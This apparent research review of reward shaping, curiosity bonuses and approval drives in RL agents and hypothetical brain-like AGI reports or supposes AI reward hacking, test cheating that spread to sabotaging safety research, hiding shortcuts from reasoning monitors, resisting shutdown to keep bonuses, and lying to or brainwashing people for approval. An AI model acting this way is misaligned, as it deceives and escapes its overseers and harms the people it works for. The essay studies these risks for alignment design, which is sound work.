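In the paper, however, the mistake is in the reward function from the start. The agent learns exactly what that function trains it to do, so the theorems show how much harm absorption could do, not that it happens. A TD learner with the correct reward function would lose any liking for the instrumental state, because every step there reduces its reward by 1. If Rigoli is right that learned values become part of what an animal treats as rewarding, the same mixing could happen inside the agent, and a well-chosen formula for the shaping reward would not prevent it.

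### Do trained agents take a learned goal elsewhere?

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent learns a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. In one of the best-known experiments, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where they earned reward by opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every one was a good policy. In mazes with more keys than chests, the agents tended to keep collecting keys they didn't need.

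The reward function was correct throughout and never gave reward for keys. The agents behaved as if a means had become an end, but when the researchers tested them, they were no longer learning, like the robot after its kitchen closed. Further training in the new mazes would have given them an incentive to change.

Researchers have studied a similar question on a larger scale in language models. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks where it could pass the tests by cheating. It learned to cheat, and then also misbehaved in settings unrelated to passing tests, for example by trying to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

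It seems more likely that the model learned something about what sort of character it was than that it came to want passed tests for their own sake. If it had wanted them for their own sake, changing the instructions shouldn't have made so much difference. A language model can learn this because it has already learned to imitate huge amounts of human writing, in which people who cheat in one way tend to do other bad things. A brain-like AGI would start without that background, and it would go on learning while it worked. So although the experiment is good evidence that training on a narrow signal can have broad effects, it is weak evidence about whether a brain-like AGI would come to want what a drive rewards for its own sake.

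### Updating desires for too long, or not long enough

Freezing an agent's values too early can preserve unwanted desires, but Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that never freezing them is also dangerous. He calls this danger *over-sculpting*. The longer an agent learns, the more closely its desires match the reward function, including its flaws. If the reward function includes human feedback, a capable AGI may discover that it can get excellent feedback by kidnapping people's families.

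*Under-sculpting* means stopping or restricting the updates before this happens. The agent's desires then depend on accidents, such as what it happened to experience first. Byrnes considers this a minor problem compared with what he calls concept extrapolation. An AGI might have learned to want "human flourishing", but a concept is a bundle of associations, and the bundle shifts as the agent learns more about the world. New technology may create situations in which some of the associations apply and others don't. People in such a situation can consult their own feelings again. An agent whose desires no longer update has nothing comparable to consult, and it may settle the question almost at random. (A commenter on the post doubted this, pointing out that language models already reason quite sensibly about strange moral cases.)

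Machine-learning engineers often stop training early to keep a model from fitting noise. Byrnes doubts that this would work for desires, because it relies on the agent learning the right thing before the flaws, and there may be no good moment to stop. He expects an AGI to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people react visibly when they catch someone misleading them.

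In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he describes a dilemma. Suppose a system labels things as good or bad, and the labels shape the agent's gut reactions. If the agent keeps updating on new labels, it eventually reaches situations where the labels no longer match what the designer intended. If it stops, its picture of the world keeps changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they used to. He finds both options intuitively unacceptable, but leans towards continued updating, partly because people already live that way. He also hopes that the AGI would use foresight to preserve the values it cares about most.

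The same post corrects the general link that Byrnes drew between restricted updating and kindness in the earlier one. In 2025, he based that link on his suggestion that people stay compassionate towards those they can't see partly because the brain stops updating its model of other people when nobody is present. He now thinks that restricted updating by itself leads to things like phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness depends on rewarding the right thing, such as the belief that others are happy.

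For a potential-based drive, the choice is easier than for other drives. Suppose the kitchen's potential comes from a circuit that detects faces, and the robot discovers that a poster of a face triggers it. Once fully trained, the robot gains nothing by hanging a poster over the workbench, because a mistaken potential doesn't change the best policy as long as the conditions of the theorem hold. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that overwrites its reward signal directly. Continued updating is therefore fairly safe for this drive, and it also removes the early liking for the kitchen.

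The robot will have other drives, though, which the designer includes because she wants it to pursue what they reward. She might reward it for making people happy, and the robot can exploit any flaw in that reward. To prevent this, she might want to stop the updates once the robot is reasonably kind. If it has a single value function, this would also freeze whatever it has learned about the kitchen by then.

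Byrnes's picture of the brain suggests a way to separate the two. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a simple fixed function that combines the Thought Assessors' separate assessments, such as how likely a plan is to lead to food, into a single judgement. When an animal is full, that function can stop counting food in a plan's favour without any relearning. A designer who gave the auxiliary drive its own assessment could let that one keep learning while she froze the others, or set its weight to zero when she deleted the drive. Setting the weight to zero would remove only the effect of what the robot had learned through that assessment. If the robot had also learned in the kitchen that company leads to praise or interesting news, the other assessments would still count in the kitchen's favour.

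## Can curiosity be rewarded without becoming a lasting aim?

A designer who can't easily remove a learned liking might look for a reward that never creates one. Researchers have tried this with curiosity, in agents much simpler than a brain-like AGI. They reward the agent for exploring and later subtract the same amount, so that the reward for exploring adds up to zero.

### How curiosity bonuses work

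The simplest curiosity bonus is α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state and α sets the strength of the drive. The first visit earns α, the second earns α/2, and the third earns α/3.

An agent in a large world rarely sees exactly the same thing twice, so other bonuses use prediction error. The agent trains a neural network to predict what it will observe next, and gets a bigger bonus when the prediction is worse. *Random network distillation* (RND), from 2018, is a variant that needs less computation. A fixed random network turns each observation into arbitrary numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. Its predictions are poor when the observation is unfamiliar.

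None of these bonuses is potential-based as it stands. They reward the agent for reaching something new but never subtract reward when it leaves. They also depend on the agent's past, so the designer can't assign each state a fixed number. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that E3B and NovelD, two popular bonuses that reset every episode, also lack the potential-based form, so they may change the best policy.

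One possible result is procrastination. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for it in DoorKey, a small maze where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. If γ is 0.995 and α is 0.025, each step of delay beside the goal reduces the agent's return by 0.005. An agent that has just arrived there can turn on the spot and receive bonuses of 0.0125, then 0.0083, then 0.0063. It wastes three steps before the bonus drops to 0.005 and waiting no longer increases its return.

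### The noisy television

Procrastination ends when the bonus gets small enough, but some bonuses never shrink that far. In 2018, Burda and colleagues put a television showing random images into a simulated maze. An agent rewarded for prediction error could get stuck watching it, because it could never learn to predict the images. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the failure as a confusion between uncertainty that shrinks as the agent learns and uncertainty that comes from randomness in the world, which prediction error measures together.

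Count bonuses shrink, but according to *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), they shrink just as fast where there is something to learn as where there isn't, so the agent still spends a lot of time on noise. RND agents have a similar problem in Montezuma's Revenge, a game where players can go a long time without scoring. They seek out deadly enemies because close escapes look unfamiliar, a behavior called "dancing with skulls".

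The distraction isn't always serious. In a maze experiment in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an RND agent spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as a goal-directed agent. Yet the television reduced the RND agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-directed agent.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, proved that better training would not solve the problem. In their example, a machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display goes dark. Playing keeps the display on, with digits that respond to the agent's buttons and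 colours that are random. The agent already knows how the display works, so playing teaches it nothing about the machine. Yet every policy that maximises a prediction-error bonus skips the inspection. The same is true of a count bonus over any period of at least 64 steps.

A common remedy is to reward *learning progress*, meaning the drop in prediction error, since an agent can't get better at predicting noise. This is close to a potential-based reward, lacking only the discount factor. Let E be the error of the agent's world model, measured over a fixed range of situations. The reward for progress is the old E minus the new E, which equals Φ(new) − Φ(old) with Φ = −E.

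The mismatched discount factor leaves a penalty of (1 − γ)E on every step. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect loses reward equal to 1% of its remaining error per step. A drive that rewards learning progress therefore has the same best policies as a mild, permanent penalty for having a poor model of the world. Putting γ back into the formula would remove this penalty too, but the guarantee would then have the same limits as for any potential that depends on what the agent knows.

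### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert almost any curiosity bonus into a safe one. Let Fₜ be the bonus at step t and Uₜ the discounted total of all bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. By definition,

Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁

If the potential Φₜ is −Uₜ, the bonus Fₜ equals γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, so every bonus already has the potential-based form. The potential depends on the future, but the program doesn't have to compute it because it only has to supply Fₜ.

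An ordinary curiosity bonus meets that requirement but fails the theorem's other one, which concerns the end of the episode, so the noisy television can still change the best policy. From step t until the final step N, the bonuses add γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ to the agent's return. The best policy stays the same if the expected value of this sum does not depend on the action taken at step t. With an ordinary bonus, Φ_N is zero and the sum is Uₜ, which depends heavily on whether the agent walks over to the television.

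Forbes and colleagues therefore set Φ_N to −U₀/γᴺ. The sum then equals minus the bonuses the agent collected before step t, each divided by γ once for every step since it was collected. No action from step t onward can change that sum. In practice, the program gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts all of them, scaled in the same way, on the last step. This method, called *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM), requires that a bonus never depend on actions the agent takes later, which is true of most curiosity bonuses.

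The later penalty must be larger than the bonus because the agent discounts future rewards. A penalty that comes D steps after a bonus of 1 has to be 1/γᴰ to cancel it. The table shows how fast this grows with D when γ is 0.99.

| Steps until repayment | Charge for a bonus of 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 2.73 |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 |
| 4,500 | about 4 × 10¹⁹ |

The longer paper adds *generalized reward matching* (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus. The program must subtract every bonus in full, exactly once, and never before giving it. With a delay of one step, a robot that gets 1 for entering an unseen room loses 1.01 on its next step, wherever it goes. This is equivalent to shaping with a changing potential, which Devlin and Kudenko proved safe, where the potential is the last bonus divided by γ.

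Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in DoorKey with the α/n bonus. Each episode lasted at most 640 steps, and training lasted 10 million steps. The table shows the results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the setting where the bonus distorts the best policy most.

| Added reward | Training steps needed (millions) | Average steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | never learned | 635 |
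| Plain bonus | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | never learned | 635 |
| Repaid at the end, average subtracted | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, average subtracted | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, average subtracted | 1.67 | 37.5 |

The agent with the plain bonus learned the task but took 62 steps, while others took fewer than 40. Taking back the bonuses at the end of the episode failed completely until the researchers subtracted the average bonus from each one. Without this correction, an agent gets small rewards throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end, so it first learns that the end of the episode is bad, even though the goal is there. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so small differences between rows mean little.

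They also tried a task that needs no curiosity, walking along a cliff to a goal 13 steps away, with ten runs per method. Agents without a bonus found the best route after about 500 episodes. Agents with a plain RND bonus took about 4,000 to do comparably well. In the final test, only the agents with no bonus and those whose bonus was subtracted one step later took the shortest route in every run.

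### When the episode is long, or never ends

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the first serious test of these methods on Montezuma's Revenge in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, using RND with γ = 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps. When the curiosity bonuses were subtracted at the end of the episode, the final penalty could reach about 10¹⁹. The agents almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point. Agents whose bonuses were subtracted one step later did better but still scored significantly less than those trained with plain RND.

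They then proposed a method, ADOPS, that doesn't take the bonus back. The agent learns two sets of values, one for the task and one for the bonuses. If an action's task value is lower than the value of what the agent would normally do, the program lowers the bonus just enough that the action still looks worse overall. If its task value is at least as high, the program raises the bonus where necessary, so that curiosity can't count against the action. Over 20 runs, a version that gradually phased in this correction beat plain RND. The proof assumes that training settles on a stable policy and that the value estimates are accurate.

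The same paper shows that GRM cannot produce some safe bonuses. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward never changes the best policy, but GRM would cancel that bonus.

A brain-like AGI might have no episodes, in which case its designer could take back the bonuses only when switching it off. The amount to be deducted grows at exactly the rate at which the agent discounts it, so the agent gains nothing by delaying shutdown for a day or a year. But if it could avoid shutdown forever, it would keep the bonuses, so PBIM would give a capable agent a reason to resist shutdown. Similarly, the robot in the endless corridor offset each deduction with a larger bonus, which would itself be deducted later.

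A fixed delay between each bonus and the penalty that cancels it avoids the problem. Bahrpeyma lists GRM as a method for episodic tasks only, because its proof applies only to them. But if the bonuses are bounded and the delay is fixed, the total not yet cancelled stays bounded, so the algebra works without episodes. The program only has to apply the remaining penalties before it is shut down.

A short delay between the curiosity bonus and the penalty that cancels it also limits the effect of a mistake about the agent's discount factor. Suppose the designer assumes 0.99 and the true factor is 0.991. If the penalty comes one step after the bonus, its discounted value is 0.1% too large. If it comes a thousand steps later, its discounted value is about 2.7 times the bonus, so the drive would make the agent avoid new things. Since nobody knows how a brain-like AGI would discount, a short delay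 is much safer.

Forbes and colleagues' other suggestion for long tasks, ADOPS, doesn't need episodes either, but it relies on the agent's task values being right in every situation where curiosity might conflict with them.

### What the agent still values afterwards

If the novelty bonus is promptly taken back, the agent soon learns that seeking novelty yields no net reward. The value it assigns to unfamiliar rooms goes to zero, much as the value the office robot assigned to the kitchen did after a few visits. This is what the designer wanted, but it also means that the drive stops encouraging exploration once the agent has learned that the bonus will be taken back.

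Forbes and colleagues see this as a reason to delay subtracting the bonus, which makes it harder for the agent to learn that the bonus adds nothing in the long run. In the easiest DoorKey setting, agents whose bonus was subtracted at the end learned more slowly than agents with the plain bonus, needing 1.67 million steps instead of 1.46 million. The researchers suggest that these agents learned to ignore the bonus before they had solved the maze. A brain-like AGI with a good model of its own rewards might predict the subtraction even after a long delay, and the bonus would then stop motivating it. The timing would be about right if the AGI already explored because it expected information to be useful. Otherwise, the drive would have lost its effect before doing its job.

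A longer delay also means that the agent likes novelty for longer, and freezing its values during that time would preserve the liking.

Another option is to let the bonus fade as novelty runs out. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fall to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. As the robot revisits a particular room, the room's value falls with the α/n bonus, which is down to a fifth of its initial size by the fifth visit. But a brain-like AGI would also have a general concept of an unfamiliar room, and the first visit to every such room earns the full bonus, so that concept should keep its value while there are new rooms to find. An office block eventually runs out of new rooms, but an AGI that can do science might never run out of new things to discover, so a bonus that fades with familiarity could still leave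 it with a permanent desire for discovery.

The designer could instead fade out the whole drive on a schedule. Forbes and colleagues tried this in Montezuma's Revenge with a method called PIES, which steadily reduced the RND bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, but they evidently still needed the bonus, because their scores fell steeply as it neared zero and never recovered. This is weak evidence against Byrnes's suggestion that programmers could switch curiosity off later, since these agents could not plan their own exploration as a mature AGI could.

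Under ADOPS, the agent still receives bonuses and values novelty, and the correction only keeps this from outweighing the task. The agent may behave exactly as the designer wants while still having the terminal desire she hoped to avoid, and that desire could affect its behaviour wherever its task values are wrong.

A designer could also give the curiosity drive to a separate learner. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) describes a method from 2021 in which one agent explores for a bonus and another learns the task. An AGI built this way could learn from the explorer's experience without being rewarded for curiosity. However, the explorer would have to be capable enough to find useful things, and its own desires might then become a problem.

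### Is curiosity worth keeping?

Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive may be necessary for general intelligence but would make misalignment worse. An AGI that liked discoveries for their own sake could always use more time, computers and laboratories, even if people wanted to use them for something else.

In a forum exchange with Byrnes, another writer agreed that an AGI needs a drive like curiosity and that it should never be the final goal. The writer grouped curiosity with *empowerment*, a drive to have as much influence as possible over what happens next, and wanted to use both only to get learning started. The writer argued that hunger, thirst and pain are satisfied too quickly to train a whole brain, whereas empowerment could explain why children play and why people learn to value money and status. Byrnes replied that an agent can work out that power is useful, so it doesn't need a separate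 drive for it.

Byrnes and the other writer disagreed about whether these drives need direction. Byrnes would add an innate interest in people. The other writer saw no need for it, and thought that an agent driven by empowerment would not get lost in meaningless patterns. The alarm example of Viteri and colleagues counts against this. In that example, the policies that earn the most from an empowerment bonus always choose to play, because an agent with a working display can control which digit comes up.

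A reward for empowerment is also harder to cancel, because it depends on what the agent could do later, which violates the assumption behind PBIM and GRM. ADOPS doesn't make that assumption, but it would leave the desire for influence in place, which is worse in an AGI than a desire to explore new places. The other writer expected that balancing these starting drives against the intended goal would be the hard part of alignment, and that most attempts would produce either a weak AGI or one that simply seeks power.

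Byrnes has since given a reason to want one form of curiosity to last. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he describes two ways people come to take pride in something. In the "person-first" pathway, someone takes up wine because the people they admire love it. In the "desire-first" pathway, someone already enjoys wine, so they admire other people who are passionate about it, and then feel proud to be that sort of person themselves.

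Byrnes proposes using the second pathway to make an AGI honest. The AGI would have an innate dislike of confusion and would enjoy understanding things. It would come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then to take pride in doing so itself. The dislike of confusion would do little for safety on its own, because any agent with goals has reason to avoid confusion. Byrnes wants to instill the pride, which he hopes would keep the AGI honest even when it could lie without being caught.

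If he is right, cancelling the drive could be a mistake. An AGI whose reward for understanding was always cancelled later would learn that understanding is worth nothing in itself, and might then not admire people who are good at it. A reward for learning progress fits the proposal better because it leaves a lasting dislike of being wrong. But the designer would have to accept an avoidable terminal desire, and hope that the resulting pride outweighs the temptation to put research ahead of people.

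The evidence for this pathway is mostly introspection. Byrnes thinks it explains his own scrupulous honesty and his urge to share what he has figured out, and he admits familiarity is part of the appeal. He is unsure how the liking turns into pride. If it depends on a mistaken belief that other people share one's tastes, a clever AGI would outgrow it, so he hopes the pride comes from some kind of cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others. He also calls the plan convoluted and worries it might not survive new technology, large differences in power, or an AGI that can modify itself. Curiosity alone would not be enough, because the last step, from admiring others to feeling proud, needs an innate drive for approval.

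## Can approval be rewarded without becoming a lasting aim?

An innate drive for approval turns other people's reactions into reward, so its effects depend on how people give praise and blame. In experiments, most people praise in a way that a reward-maximising agent can exploit.

### How people praise a learner

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk into a house. The garden was a grid of nine tiles. A path ran from the bottom left corner up the side and along the top to the door, and flowerbeds covered the other four tiles. Each person watched 24 moves, each by a different dog, and responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

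On average, people rewarded steps towards the house and punished steps into the flowers. A dog could exploit this by following the path almost to the door, cutting back through the flowerbeds and starting again. One lap earned an average of 1.20, and 36 of the 39 people gave a net reward for it. Seventeen of them tended to reward any step along the path, even away from the house, so a dog could also earn treats by pacing back and forth. Only one person gave the pattern of feedback that a reward-maximising dog would need.

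This is the bicycle problem again, with people giving the reward, but it doesn't mean they are bad teachers. Ho and colleagues think that people use praise to communicate. A child who gets a sticker for using the toilet is supposed to conclude that using the toilet was right, not that it is a good way to get stickers. Punishment seems to work similarly. According to *Punishment*, people expect a punishment that carries a message but doesn't make the offender worse off to be as effective as one that does make the offender worse off.

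*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) reports more experiments by the same group, Ho, Cushman and colleagues. In one, 41 people trained a single dog that improved over time and then did the task perfectly for seven days. People gradually praised it less. By the end, a lap through the flowerbeds earned only about 0.19, not significantly different from zero, but each correct step still earned some praise.

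In the last set of experiments, 540 people trained real learning algorithms, presented as dogs or as a four-year-old boy. Some algorithms treated the feedback as evidence about what the teacher wanted, and people taught these the whole task. Others treated it as reward to maximise, and these learned to stay on the path but often went back for more praise instead of finishing. Their teachers did not respond by cutting the praise, and in one version they gave slightly more of it to the algorithms that planned ahead, as a brain-like AGI would. Those algorithms were also harder to train than the ones that learned by trial and error, because they were better at finding ways to collect praise repeatedly.

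The task was possible, since simulated teachers who punished backward steps and saved their large reward for the door could train every algorithm. Professional AGI trainers would presumably do better than online volunteers with a few minutes' practice, but their learner would also be much better at finding loops.

One response is to build an agent that treats praise as evidence of what its teacher considers right. This prevents the loops, but it assumes that the agent already wants to do it. For this agent, praise supplies only information, so the motive needs another source, such as an innate drive for approval.

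### Turning advice into a potential

A dog trainer can also break the loop by punishing each backward step enough to cancel the reward for the forward one. Potential-based shaping does this automatically, but the trainer first has to give every situation a number, and people more naturally call an action "good" or "bad". Harutyunyan and colleagues' 2015 method was supposed to convert such advice into a potential, but Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found a flaw in it in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020).

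Let A be the advice for an action, for example 1 for "good" and 0 for no comment. The program learns a second value function, Φ, from the reward −A. Once it has finished learning,

Φ(s, a) = −A + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the agent's next action. Rearranging gives

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A

The left side is the shaping reward, so the agent ends up receiving the advice itself as a plain bonus. If a supervisor's praise were worth 4.5 each time the corridor robot reached B, the robot would shuttle back and forth forever, as it did for the original bonus.

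The shaping rewards still telescope, but they add up to −Φ(s, a), which depends on the action and so doesn't cancel when the agent compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues thought that Φ here was the potential's initial value, which they set to zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that it is the current value, which changes as the agent learns the advice.

A test in a world of four cells, where an adviser rewarded every step away from the goal, confirmed this. Agents using the original method never settled on the best route, even with extra exploration. Adding the current Φ back to the learned values before choosing an action fixed that. But with a helpful adviser, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative, so the correction subtracts more from a recommended action than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

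### Advice that never becomes reward

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, PIES, keeps the advice out of the reward. (The curiosity experiments on Montezuma's Revenge used a version of it that faded the bonus instead.) The agent learns its ordinary Q-values from the task alone and learns the long-term value of following the advice separately. It then picks the action with the highest value of

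Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Subtracting Φ favours recommended actions because Φ is negative for them. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero over a set number of episodes. After that, the agent chooses actions using only its task values.

In the four-cell world, agents found the best route even with the bad adviser. Good advice also sped up learning in a 20-by-20 grid and in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart. But the researchers chose how fast the advice faded by trying several settings. In the four-cell world, the best setting was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer who doesn't know how good her advice is would have to guess the setting.

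This approach has a clear advantage over shaping when the approval drive is meant to be temporary. The critic never receives praise as reward, so it has no offset to unlearn when the praise stops. In a brain-like AGI, the designer could similarly use a separate Thought Assessor for approval and gradually reduce its weight to zero.

Two problems remain. If praised actions usually lead to task reward, the agent may learn to value praise as a sign of that reward, although this value should fade if the connection ends. The more serious problem is that the advice has its own long-term value function. While ξ is high, an agent that plans well would favour whatever brings the most praise in the long run, which could include fooling the adviser. Some versions of TAMER, an older method, avoid this by using only a prediction of the immediate feedback. Behboudian and colleagues consider that less general,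 but in a capable AGI the short-sightedness might be an advantage.

### From approval to pride

If Byrnes is right, human approval differs from these signals because people can get it by thinking. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he proposes that a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem issues several social rewards. Which one it issues depends on whether you regard another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you. A friend's happiness brings what he calls Sympathy Reward. If the friend is happy while thinking about you, the circuit issues Approval Reward. The signs flip for enemies, so their displeasure feels good.

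The circuit is a hypothesis. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, Byrnes says that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the cells that would distinguish friend from enemy.

Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how a thought can trigger reward. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in view, but not for one that is nearby but out of sight. If seeing the spider were the only unpleasant part, people would learn to close their eyes. Byrnes therefore suggests that a learned predictor feeds into the reward circuit and responds to anything that resembles the original trigger. The thought of a hidden spider then produces a real negative reward, and further learning doesn't remove the aversion. In the same way, someone who realises that a confusing remark an hour ago was a compliment gets a reward immediately.

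People can therefore reward themselves at any moment by imagining how they look to someone they admire. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and he calls the feeling pride. If your friends like baggy jeans, you feel a little proud when you wear them. If your friends admire honesty, telling the truth can feel good even when none of them will find out.

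This explains why people follow norms, but a commenter on *Social drives 2* doubted that it explains why they enforce them. Punishing a liar wins approval only if everyone already takes punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that the pattern could start without any norms. Two sisters who want different dinners get in each other's way and become angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that people get angry at what they dislike, so getting angry at a liar then shows an honest friend that you are on their side. An AGI with this drive might likewise learn to attack people's faults to look good.

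Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) follow Adam Smith in separating the wish for a good reputation from a felt duty to do what others expect, which they call a "sense of should". They argue that someone who cared only about reputation would be motivated only to appear to follow norms, while people who feel the duty conform without aiming at any reward, social or otherwise. Pride as Byrnes describes it could produce the same behaviour, since the rewarding thought can come without any plan to impress anyone. But if concern for reputation and the sense of duty have separate sources, giving an AGI a drive for approval might reproduce only the concern for reputation.

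### Coming across well instead of being good

Byrnes has a similar worry about the "person-first" pathway, in which an agent takes up whatever the people it admires value. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagines an AGI that wants the approval of a man named Hugh. The designers can choose Hugh, for instance by building a face recogniser into the reward circuit, which gives them more control than parents have over whom their teenagers admire. They have much less control over how the AGI tries to please him. Hugh will express approval every time he approves, including times when honesty is not involved. Byrnes therefore expects the AGI to learn to come across in a way that Hugh likes, and to lie and cheat when that works better.

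The problem applies to any reward that depends only on visible behaviour, because punishing an agent for lying looks the same as punishing it for getting caught. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes expects an agent trained this way to learn that it benefits from breaking the rules as long as nobody notices. For example, if a designer penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned a shortcut, the model could avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

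Byrnes expects an AGI to learn not to get caught misleading people before it learns not to mislead them. If he is right, designers can't count on the agent to win approval honestly until they have fixed its values.

He also considers a far more powerful AGI that wants people to admire it. Such an AGI could brainwash them into adoring fans, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more.

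### Paying for changes in esteem

Potential-based shaping would remove these incentives. Let E be the agent's standing with a particular person, within fixed limits, and let the drive pay

γE′ − E

where E′ is the standing after the latest step. This is ordinary potential-based shaping with E as the potential. The person's opinion is part of the state of the world, so the theorem applies even if the agent can't observe that opinion directly.

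Suppose an office manager rates the robot's standing from 0 to 10. Its standing is now 5, and the discount factor is 0.9. The robot has just broken her favourite cup. It can confess, which lowers its standing to 3, or hide the pieces and stay at 5. It could also raise its standing to 10 by doing something that deserves her trust or by brainwashing her. For simplicity, each plan takes one step and its effect lasts forever. In the last row, the robot hides the pieces and also imagines her praising it, which counts as a standing of 7 for one step. The final column shows the total reward for each plan if the drive gave the robot its standing as reward at every step.

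| Plan | Shaping reward, first step | Shaping reward, later steps | Discounted total | Total if paid E′ each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own up | −2.3 | −0.3 each | −5 | 30 |
| Hide the pieces | −0.5 | −0.5 each | −5 | 50 |
| Earn her trust | 4 | −1 each | −5 | 100 |
| Brainwash her | 4 | −1 each | −5 | 100 |
| Hide the pieces and imagine praise | 1.3 | −2.5, then −0.5 each | −5 | 52 |

The plain reward has the faults that Byrnes describes. A robot gets more reward for hiding the pieces than for owning up, and as much for brainwashing as for deserving trust. In practice brainwashing might bring more reward, because trust takes longer to earn. Imagined praise adds 2 each time, so a robot could also spend its days imagining praise.

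With the shaping reward, every plan totals −5, the negative of the robot's starting standing. If the robot had started at 0, winning the manager's full esteem would add 9 at once. Losing it a step later would subtract 10, which discounts to 9, and keeping it forever would subtract 1 per step, which also discounts to a total of 9, so the sum would be 0 either way. Imagining praise adds 1.8 more than not imagining it, then subtracts 2 more on the next step, which discounts to 1.8 and cancels the gain.

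The robot's total also depends on how the program handles the manager's departure. Suppose she retires, and the program stops counting her opinion without subtracting anything. A robot that raised its standing to 10 just before then would keep its total of 4, so it would do best to win people over and then get rid of them. To prevent this, the program has to treat her departure as a fall in standing to zero and subtract the full 10. The robot's total is then 4 − 9 = −5 again.

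A wrong discount factor also brings back part of the problem. If the designer assumes 0.95 but the robot discounts by 0.9, a standing of E is worth an extra 0.5E over the long run. Hiding the pieces then earns the robot 1 more than owning up, and brainwashing earns it more than either.

Even if everything is set correctly, the robot has to learn that esteem brings no net reward. The first time it manipulates someone, it gets a pleasant surprise of 4, which small penalties cancel only over many later steps. This delay caused only a few wasted visits to the kitchen, but with people the robot might do permanent harm before learning this.

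The program would also need a way to measure E. If the drive works as Byrnes describes, it relies on the agent's own learned guess about what the other person feels. The potential then depends on the learner, so Bahrpeyma's warning about such potentials applies. An agent that knew the circuit's weaknesses would still gain nothing by fooling it, as long as each false rise in E led to an equal penalty later.

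### Approval that cancels can't make an agent good

Honesty brings no gain under this formula either. In the table, earning the manager's trust is worth as much as brainwashing her, and owning up is worth as much as hiding the pieces. If the robot has some other reason to hide them, such as avoiding an hour of cleaning, the approval drive gives it no reason not to. The formula also doesn't remove the practical benefits of being well thought of, such as access to locked rooms, so the robot may still manipulate people to get those.

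By the theorem, adding a potential-based reward doesn't change which policy is best. So if an approval drive makes honesty the best policy where lying would otherwise have been best, it can't be potential-based. An approval drive whose rewards cancel out can help the agent learn, but it can't give the agent a lasting reason to behave well.

If the reward for approval always cancelled out, an agent would learn that admiration is worth nothing overall. Imagining admiration would then lose its appeal too, so pride doesn't solve the problem.

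A cancelling drive might still have a lasting influence. It could make a young agent attend to people and learn what they object to, which would be useful if another drive made it care. It could also affect which habits the agent and the people around it settle into, as shaping did in Devlin and Kudenko's two-agent game. An agent that had learned to cooperate this way might have good reason to continue after the drive stopped mattering. But that reason would depend on people being able to respond if the agent stopped, so the reason would weaken as the agent grew more powerful.

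### The case for letting approval last

Cancelling the value of approval would defeat the purpose of designs that depend on a lasting concern for it. For example, Paul Christiano built much of his alignment research in the 2010s on the idea of an AGI that does only what its human supervisors would want it to do, as Byrnes explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*. Such an agent would not lie to its supervisors, because they wouldn't want it to.

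Byrnes has a different reason for wanting approval to last. He expects Sympathy Reward alone to produce an AGI that cares only about the amount of pleasure and might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. In people, approval counters this by making them proud to respect others' wishes. He thinks scrupulous honesty and sincere helpfulness can come only from this kind of pride.

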